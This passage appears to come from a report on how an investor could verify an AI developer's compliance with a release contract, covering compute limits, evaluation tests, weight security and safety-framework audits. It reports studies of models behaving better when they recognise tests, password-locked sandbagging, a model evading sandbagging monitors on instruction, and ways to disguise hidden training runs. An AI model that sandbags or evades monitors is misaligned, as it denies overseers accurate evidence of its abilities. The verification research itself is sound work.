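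An experiment on a newer model points to the same conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs with the line and 34 per cent without it. The line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

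In OpenAI's study of six models, all six respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The researchers could only roughly match tests with real cases. They suggest that the result depended on the purpose the model attributed to the test. When the model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when it took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions planted in the task.

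*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

The size and even the direction of recognition's effect vary between models and tests, so a verifier can't correct for it by tightening the threshold by a fixed amount. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers the verifier's detection rate p, and one that behaves worse raises the false alarm rate q. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness influences Mythos 5.2 without estimating how it changes the model's behaviour.

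Some evaluators have responded by declining to draw conclusions. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and the model showed high awareness of being tested. For these reasons, Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. An outside evaluator gave no alignment assessment of another frontier model because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A release contract therefore needs a rule for inconclusive findings, or the investor and developer will each claim that such a finding favours them.

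More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the next turn of each, using simulated tools. Another AI model then compared each replay with the original session and picked the replay as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions.

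The verifier should probably conceal its identity too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the AI research lab Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it's being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new problems.

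### When a low score is a pass

Sellers of ordinary goods want them to perform well under inspection. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer in the hypothetical deal wants its model to do poorly, because it gets paid if the model scores below the threshold. This gives the developer a motive for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge.

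Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed honestly, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models by studying the models' answers, varying the prompts and probing internal activity.

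The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers (p = 0.5) and wrongly accused all three honest models (q = 1). At those rates, a developer under a release contract would do better by sandbagging than by being honest, but five models are far too few to estimate either rate. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the investigators classified two correctly.

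Training was more useful for restoring the performance of models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag, than for identifying them. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A verifier that only needs to know what a model can do could train it before testing it, without determining whether it was sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

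A password would also get around the fingerprint check. A developer could have the locked model approved and then put the password in the standing instructions used for customers, without changing any weights. The verifier would need to test the model with those exact instructions.

Monitoring may not catch this kind of underperformance either. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag without being caught, the model could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. That shows what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI also found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for any goal far beyond the task itself. For now, investors probably have more reason to worry about developers deliberately making their models underperform.

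### Looking without taking secrets

Unlike a warehouse inspector who leaves the goods behind, a verifier of an AI system might leave with a copy of the weights, which are the product itself. Notes on how the developer trained the model could also be worth a great deal to a rival. The verifier can avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's machines and taking away only the results. Inspectors in other fields also see sensitive material. Software escrow testers rebuild trade-secret code, and IAEA staff visited Iran's centrifuge workshops.

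Rules on what evaluators may publish are harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving the right to redact amounts to giving up on safety, and the law professor Lilian Edwards expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

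A release contract avoids part of this dispute because the escrow agent needs only the result. The verifier can read confidential logs and sign a certificate that discloses none of them. But the investor then can't check the verifier's reasoning and has to rely on the verifier's competence and honesty. The verifier also needs confidential access to more than documents. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

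### Where software is easier to inspect

Software is easier to test repeatedly than physical goods. A crash test destroys the car, so the engineer needs another for the next run. Apollo could repeat one task 10,000 times with Astra and run 20,000 further trials in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. Astra falsified nothing in those trials.

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises 2025 work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during tests until it behaved as it did with real users. This is a promising way to address evaluation awareness, but it requires access to the model's internals.

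Physical products also pass inspections that sample their behaviour imperfectly. If a drug causes no serious reactions in a trial of 3,000 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. Regulators may approve it anyway and keep monitoring patients. Drug trials also have a counterpart to evaluation awareness, because patients who know they are getting the treatment often report feeling better. Researchers address this by giving the comparison group an identical-looking placebo.

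Aircraft certification depends even less on direct testing. Regulators want each type of catastrophic system failure in an airliner to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. By the earlier arithmetic, a direct test would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead test components, analyse how they fail and add backups.

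The small number of tests is therefore at most part of the reason AI is harder to inspect. Engineers can calculate how a wing carries its load and which failures would bring the aircraft down, but nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour from its weights in the same way. Probes of a model's internals can detect particular properties, but they make errors. A verifier must therefore rely on behavioural tests more than an aircraft certifier does, even though the model may react to being tested.

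### Which assumptions are hard to satisfy

The table rates each assumption for an AI model and suggests how a release contract might deal with it.

| Assumption | Difficulty for an AI model | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected item is the one in use | Low with access to the serving machines, high from outside | Fingerprint checks on random dates |
| The sample represents the whole | High for rare or planted faults | A certificate that states the highest failure rate the tests leave plausible |
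| Inspection does not change behaviour | High, with an effect of unknown direction | A rule for inconclusive findings and a later review of real use |
| Copies and later changes are detectable | Low for declared files, high for undeclared copies | A list of approved weights, prompts and tools, with triggers for a new test |
| Inspection does not take secrets | Moderate | Work on the developer's machines and a certificate without confidential detail |

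For the evaluation condition, the investor could pay 60 million dollars when the verifier certifies that a fingerprinted model, with listed prompts and tools, scored below the threshold, and leave the other 40 million in escrow until the verifier has reviewed three months of real use. The review would catch common failures that the tests missed, but too late to prevent them. If the investor fears a single catastrophic failure, it needs a separate condition that limits what the model can reach, such as a ban on connecting it to the internet.

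## Checking how computing power was used

The first condition in the hypothetical deal is that the developer trains no model with more than an agreed amount of compute. Better tests of a model don't help much in checking this, because a finished model file does not record how many operations went into training it, and a run that broke the limit may have produced a model that the verifier never sees. The verifier therefore has to show that no run exceeded the limit.

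### Four claims behind one limit

Nobody can search everywhere, so Baker and colleagues replace the search with bookkeeping. The developer declares its chips as well as their uses, and the split between declared and undeclared uses becomes four claims for the verifier to confirm:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. The declared work complies with the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
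4. The developer has no undeclared chips that could do large-scale work.

If all four are true, no large violation can have taken place. The framework counts chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

For a compute limit, the second claim can be checked by comparing two numbers, provided the contract defines a run. Otherwise, a developer could train a model using 60 per cent of the limit, then start a "new" run of the same size from the resulting weights. Each run would comply, but training the final model would have used 120 per cent of the limit. The contract should therefore count all the training that contributed to a model's weights.

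A developer that intends to cheat will violate the claim that the verifier is worst at checking. Suppose the verifier would detect 90 per cent of violations of the first three claims but only 20 per cent of violations that use undeclared chips. The detection rate p is then effectively 0.2. With the usual false alarm rate of 0.1, the 100 million dollars in escrow deters only violations worth up to 10 million, and improving the other three checks would not raise that figure.

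### Adding up the chips

Compute accounting tests the third claim by comparing what the declared chips could have done with what the developer says they did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula:

compute = number of chips × peak rate × active seconds × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

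Suppose the developer declares 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 3.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The contract limits any training run to 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer declares one training run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and says it used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for serving customers and small experiments, for a total of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The unexplained 0.31 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too small for a prohibited run.

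The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. All amounts in the table are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Assumed utilisation | Capacity | Declared work | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.72 | 2.80 | −0.08 |
| 40% | 3.11 | 2.80 | 0.31 |
| 45% | 3.50 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 3.89 | 2.80 | 1.09 |

If the verifier assumes 35 per cent utilisation, the developer seems to have done more work than its chips could perform, but if it assumes 50 per cent, the developer had room for a hidden run above the limit. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task and the software, and that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training. They advise the verifier to assume a high figure, because a developer that is more efficient than the verifier assumes can hide the extra computation. But an honest developer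 with mediocre software may then be unable to explain its apparent spare capacity. The verifier could reduce these false alarms by modelling the particular workload or by helping the developer reach the assumed efficiency.

Small remainders can also add up. If the developer leaves 0.31 × 10²⁵ unexplained in each of four successive quarters, the total is 1.24 × 10²⁵, enough for a prohibited run spread over a year. At a developer with 100,000 chips, the same 10 per cent gap would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ in a single quarter, enough for three runs at the limit. This kind of accounting works best when the limit is large compared with the developer's total capacity.

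The subtraction also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate its other uses of compute, because that makes its training run look smaller. If it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ on customers and experiments but declared 1.9 × 10²⁵, the extra 0.7 × 10²⁵ and the remainder of 0.31 × 10²⁵ would together be just enough for a run above the limit. The third claim therefore depends on the first.

### The available evidence

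The verifier can draw on several kinds of evidence, most of which are still in development.

| Evidence | What the verifier has to assume | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of declared work | The developer has not designed its data or code to fool the re-run | Limited experiments |
| Cryptographic proofs | The proof covers the right program and data | Demonstrations on small models |
| Cloud providers' records | The provider is honest and the developer uses no others | Partly in use |
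| Power measurements | Nobody has tampered with the meter or its reference data | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Recording of network traffic | There is no other way to get data out of the building | Design with a small software simulation |
| Reports signed by the chips | Nobody has altered the chip or extracted its key | Basic versions in use, complete records proposed |
| Chips that enforce the limit | The protective case and its supply chain are sound | Proposal |
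| Inspections and staff interviews | The verifier visits the right places and somebody talks | Established in other fields |

### Re-running the declared work

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier can pick random segments of the run, each between two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training and check whether it produces roughly the same weights. If the developer faked 50 of a run's 1,000 segments, repeating 60 random segments gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake and uses 6 per cent of the original compute.

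To keep the model's weights secret, the parties can run this check on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and secures the machines, and the developer controls what information leaves the room.

A careful forger could join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one, so that only the join is false. A verifier who sampled 60 of 1,000 segments would find the join just 6 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment with methods that need little computation, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer might also write a program that appears to train a model but copies in weights prepared beforehand and hidden in the training data. The verifier can make this much harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the data. That defence does not apply to training in which the model generates its own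 data as it goes.

For compute accounting, the verifier must also look for padding, such as a job the developer declared twice or code full of operations the developer never ran. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may invent new attacks. Honest re-runs can differ slightly because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance.

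With a cryptographic proof, the verifier would not have to repeat any of the computation or trust the chips. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of its data and program, and later a short proof that running the program on the data produced a particular model. Anyone could check the proof quickly, and like the proof in the Sudoku sale, it would reveal neither the data nor the weights. But creating the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so researchers have demonstrated the method only on small models, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP appears far too large for now. A developer could also conduct a hidden run and publish no proof of it.

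### Watching the declared chips

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has much of the evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an audit that adds up each customer's compute from allocation logs, bills and usage data. Providers keep such records to charge customers and detect fraud, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this source of evidence as already partly operational. An investor could ask for these records today. A developer that owns its chips keeps its own logs, so the verifier needs evidence from outside.

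Electricity use is one outside source of evidence. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs on a cluster that was supposed to be serving customers, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It needed only two readings a second from a meter on the building's supply.

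They then tried eight ways to hide the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, this disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that holds at larger scale, a developer seeking the benefit of a hidden 1 × 10²⁵ run would need at least 1.9 × 10²⁵ in unexplained capacity, which the accounting check would be more likely to catch.

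Repeated checks can produce false alarms even at low error rates. If the verifier ran the one-day test every day for a year, and the errors were independent, an honest developer would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The contract should require an investigation after an alarm, rather than an automatic refusal of payment.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip, and fitted a model only to periods when the chip was idle or answering requests. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording used to fit the model, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong,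 so the verifier would need to supervise that recording closely.

Other work with a regular cycle can also look like training in power data, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from heavy computing such as climate simulation. The developer in the hypothetical deal is allowed to train models below the limit, so signs of training on a cluster it declared for training are little evidence of a violation. The method is more useful on clusters that the developer says it uses only to serve customers.

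### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to record everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Their device would sit on every data cable and work as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's addressing information in which someone could hide a message. Where it needs random values, the developer and the verifier generate them jointly, so neither can choose them.
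2. It sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends the verifier only the hash, while the developer stores the contents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. For each one, the developer has to produce the matching contents inside a secure facility and re-run the work that it says produced them.

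Each side supplies some of the processors. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let each side check what the other's processors send, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much storage would be needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed for a year. In their worst case, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the developer would store 1,260 petabytes of content. Disks for the content would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing packets in larger groups and compressing the content could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

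The device does not exist yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. But other engineers have built packet-cleaning devices that work that fast. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They do not estimate when a full-scale version would be ready.

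They also calculate that a dishonest developer could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step), because re-runs don't match the original answers perfectly. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical answers every time would prevent most of this leakage.

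The design has a more basic weakness as a check on a compute limit. It aims to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but a developer breaks the limit by training an oversized model, even if the weights never leave. The recordings help rule this out only if the work the verifier confirms from them accounts for nearly all of the cluster's capacity.

### Reports signed by the chips

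The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software. That software could log every job, and the chip could sign the log with a secret key stored on the chip. The verifier would then know which code and data the chip had used without inferring it from power readings.

Parts of this technology are already in use. Nvidia, Google and other companies have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and get a signed result. UK AISI tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But the verifier of a compute limit needs a complete log from which the developer can't omit a job, and Baker and colleagues only outline how to produce one.

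Tampering is a serious concern, because the developer may have the chips in its own building for years. Security features in ordinary processors have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in the physical design once a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

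The verifier must also trust the chip maker, which normally approves the software and could build in a secret way to bypass the checks. This worries rival states most, but it also matters in the hypothetical deal if the supplier makes the promised chips itself, because it ships them only after the developer passes. An independent laboratory could cut open a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the published design. That would be slow and expensive, and the maker would have to disclose its trade secrets.

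### Chips that enforce the limit

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding purpose-built security hardware to AI chips. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor", which handles all data going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the system would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Guarantee processors in different cases could exchange encrypted messages and jointly certify that a model used less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

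The same processor could enforce a compute limit. The parties would load the limit into its software, and the chips would stop when a run reached it. The processor could also block the chip unless it received an approved update at set intervals, such as every three months. The chip's owner might be able to change the rules alone, or changes might require the consent of several parties.

When enforcement built into chips works, those chips won't perform a prohibited run however much the developer would gain from it, whereas the threat of withholding money may fail if the gain is large enough. Enforcement also makes errors more harmful, since a fault could halt legitimate work, and anyone who controlled the updates could shut the developer down. To reduce the risk of abuse, Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve each rule, or using the hardware only for verification.

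The design is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification methods "could take several years". Early versions might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof case.

### Chips that the developer never declared

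All this equipment monitors only chips that the verifier knows about. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run at the limit needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 3,200 of the example chips for 90 days. Renting them at an assumed 2 dollars per chip-hour would cost about 14 million dollars, which a large developer could easily hide in its accounts. The developer could also divide the work among five cloud companies, so that each saw only a fifth of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need to share information to detect this.

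Governments could look for hidden chips by tracking chips from the factory and inspecting a random sample of their locations, or by searching for unregistered data centres using satellite images and suppliers' records. A private verifier has far less reach, but it can examine the developer's bank records and cloud bills, ask the main providers to confirm what they supplied, and interview staff.

Interviews may be useful because large training runs involve many people, any of whom might know of work that the developer left out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developer could be required to send all relevant employees to regular private meetings at an office that the verifier controls, so that attending would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues consider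 such programmes close to ready for use but can't say how well they would work. A small, loyal team might keep undeclared work secret, and developers will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

An investor could reasonably separate what the verifier can measure from what it can't. The certificate might state that the unexplained work on named clusters stayed below half the limit. For undeclared chips, the investor could rely on a signed promise from the developer, supported by financial records and interviews, with a penalty if the promise proves false.

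### When the same compute goes further

A compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. In one year, a developer that stays at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. In two years, it could train one that would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

The contract could lower the limit each year to compensate, but this makes verification harder. After two years the limit would be 0.25 × 10²⁵, which is less than the 0.31 × 10²⁵ left unexplained at 40 per cent utilisation, so the verifier could no longer rule out a violation even on the declared chips. Baker and colleagues accept that rules on compute probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before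 others can build such systems. In a contract that runs for several years, the investor would do better to treat the compute limit as temporary and rely increasingly on tests of what the models can do.

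## Checking a model and the organisation behind it

The other three conditions in the hypothetical deal concern the model's evaluation scores, the security of its weights and the developer's adherence to its safety framework. The verifier needs access to the model and to the developer's internal records and staff, because meters and chip counts can't show whether any of these conditions is met. The strength of the certificate depends on how much access the verifier gets and for how long.

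### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but still assumes that the parts it samples represent the rest and that nobody is deceiving it. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and should give a reliable answer even about a well-funded developer that takes every opportunity to cheat.

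| Level | Access | Duration | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Months | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
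| AAL-3 | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | Several years | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records of all infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several audit teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment starts soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 audit would cost about 1 per cent of the $100 million in the hypothetical deal, roughly the share that governments paid import inspectors.

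The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the rest. A developer may run internal research models, or versions for particular customers, with fewer safeguards than its main product. It may also defend that product well but leave its training servers exposed. But a wider audit is harder to do precisely. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variance. The contract should therefore keep each condition narrow, even if the audit is broad.

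Brundage and colleagues leave open which level suits which purpose. The assignments below are inferences from what they expect each level to detect.

| Condition | What the verifier must see | Whom it must interview | What it can certify | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation threshold | The final model, versions without safeguards, the developer's own test records | Staff who ran the tests and prepared the release | The model scored below the threshold under stated methods | AAL-2 |
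| Weight security | Access logs, permission settings, live demonstrations | Security staff and engineers who can reach the weights | The specified controls worked when tested | AAL-2 for a sample of controls, AAL-3 for all |
| Safety framework | The dated framework, release checklists, decision records | Those who approved the release and those who did the required work | Named steps took place before a named release | AAL-2 for one release, AAL-3 for the whole company |

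Checking the compute limit would require AAL-3, the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect undisclosed large training runs. They considered that level infeasible in January 2026.

### Access for testing the model

AAL-1 is too weak for the evaluation threshold because an audit at that level can miss abilities that appear only under skilled testing. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging and confirm that customers get the same model it examined.

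Many outside evaluators have had only black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers. *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't.

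Charnock and colleagues base three access levels on this argument. They wrote the levels for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term in practical detail.

- **AL1** is black-box access with some extras. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning, switch off its safety filters and test a version that the developer never trained to refuse requests. They also learn which tools and standing instructions the model has.
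- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, more detail on the developer's test methods, and the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.
- **AL3** opens the model's internals completely, along with full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The model's output probabilities help an evaluator measure rare faults. With black-box access, an evaluator has to ask tens of thousands of times to learn whether a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. If it can also see the probabilities, it can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single pass, though not the chance of every other equally harmful wording.

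The same information can expose the developer's secrets. An evaluator could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and access to the model's internals at AL3 might help it reconstruct some of the weights. Fine-tuning experiments also produce methods for defeating the model's safeguards, and an attacker could steal these methods from the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts and monitored rooms. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today.

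Time is a more immediate constraint. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, which the code considers appropriate for most evaluations. But Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule because evaluators who see probabilities need fewer samples, but using that access also takes time. The developer may change the model substantially during a four-week evaluation, so the contract could require a shorter second test of the final file.

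Outside evaluators have gained more access since 2024. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of none that had tried full white-box testing on a closed model. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs. The evaluators have yet to report, so it is too early to say how much they will learn from the extra access.

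A release contract should list the access the verifier will get, not just cite a level, because the two scales define their levels differently. For example, Brundage and colleagues include raw token scores at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues withhold them until AL2.

The contract also has to specify whether the threshold applies with safeguards on or off. The hypothetical deal calls for testing the deployed model, which might score low only because it refuses to answer. That low score could satisfy an investor worried about what ordinary customers might do with the model. But a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, so the score with safeguards on is reassuring only while the weights stay secure.

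### Testing the locks on the weights

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned security controls, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, staff would get access to model weights only temporarily, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

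A verifier can test controls like these directly, for example by asking a senior engineer to try to copy the weights without a second person's approval, or by opening a decoy file and timing the security team's response. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends "walkthroughs", in which the reviewer follows a process from start to finish and records who does each step. A walkthrough can reveal problems that would not appear in a policy document, such as engineers routinely approving each other's requests without reading them.

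Reviewers usually test a random selection of controls. Suppose the contract lists 40, the developer has neglected 4 of them, and the verifier tests 10. The chance that it picks none of the neglected controls is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30,

so it catches the violation 70 per cent of the time. With the usual false alarm rate of 0.1, the 100 million dollars in escrow would then deter neglect that saves the developer up to 60 million. Few of these controls should cost anything like that much, so a sample may be enough to make a developer maintain them. It would not be enough for an investor who fears that a single missing control will let a thief in.

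Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a general information security standard, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Neither fact establishes that an outsider has tested the machines that hold the model weights. Companies usually publicise such certificates but keep the underlying reports confidential, so the investor should ask for the scope of the audit as well as the result.

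The contract must also name the attackers the controls should stop. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A contract that required "ASL-3 security" without giving the policy's date would have become easier to satisfy that day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry protect more dangerous models more strongly, roughly at SL4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, but Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow this recommendation unilaterally.

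Inspection also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. The verifier's notes on a developer's weak points would be valuable to a thief, so they too should stay on the developer's premises.

### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

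In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which considers whether the framework would keep risks acceptably low. A developer can therefore pass a compliance review even if its framework is inadequate. The hypothetical deal requires only compliance, so the investor should read the framework carefully before signing.

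No single type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on review experience and handling secrets but low on AI expertise. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR high on AI expertise but low on review experience, and suggest pairing the two. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. In a release arrangement, privilege could be a problem if it let the developer withhold an adverse finding from the investor.

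The evidence comes in four tiers, which a single rule can illustrate. Suppose the framework requires a safety committee to approve every new model.

1. *Structural* evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows that the committee exists.
2. *Procedural* evidence, such as an approval email, shows that it signed off on the model.
3. *Operational* evidence comes from watching people work and talking to them. Interviews might reveal that the committee received 200 pages of test results an hour before it voted.
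4. *Technical* evidence, such as system logs, shows whether the model went live before or after the vote.

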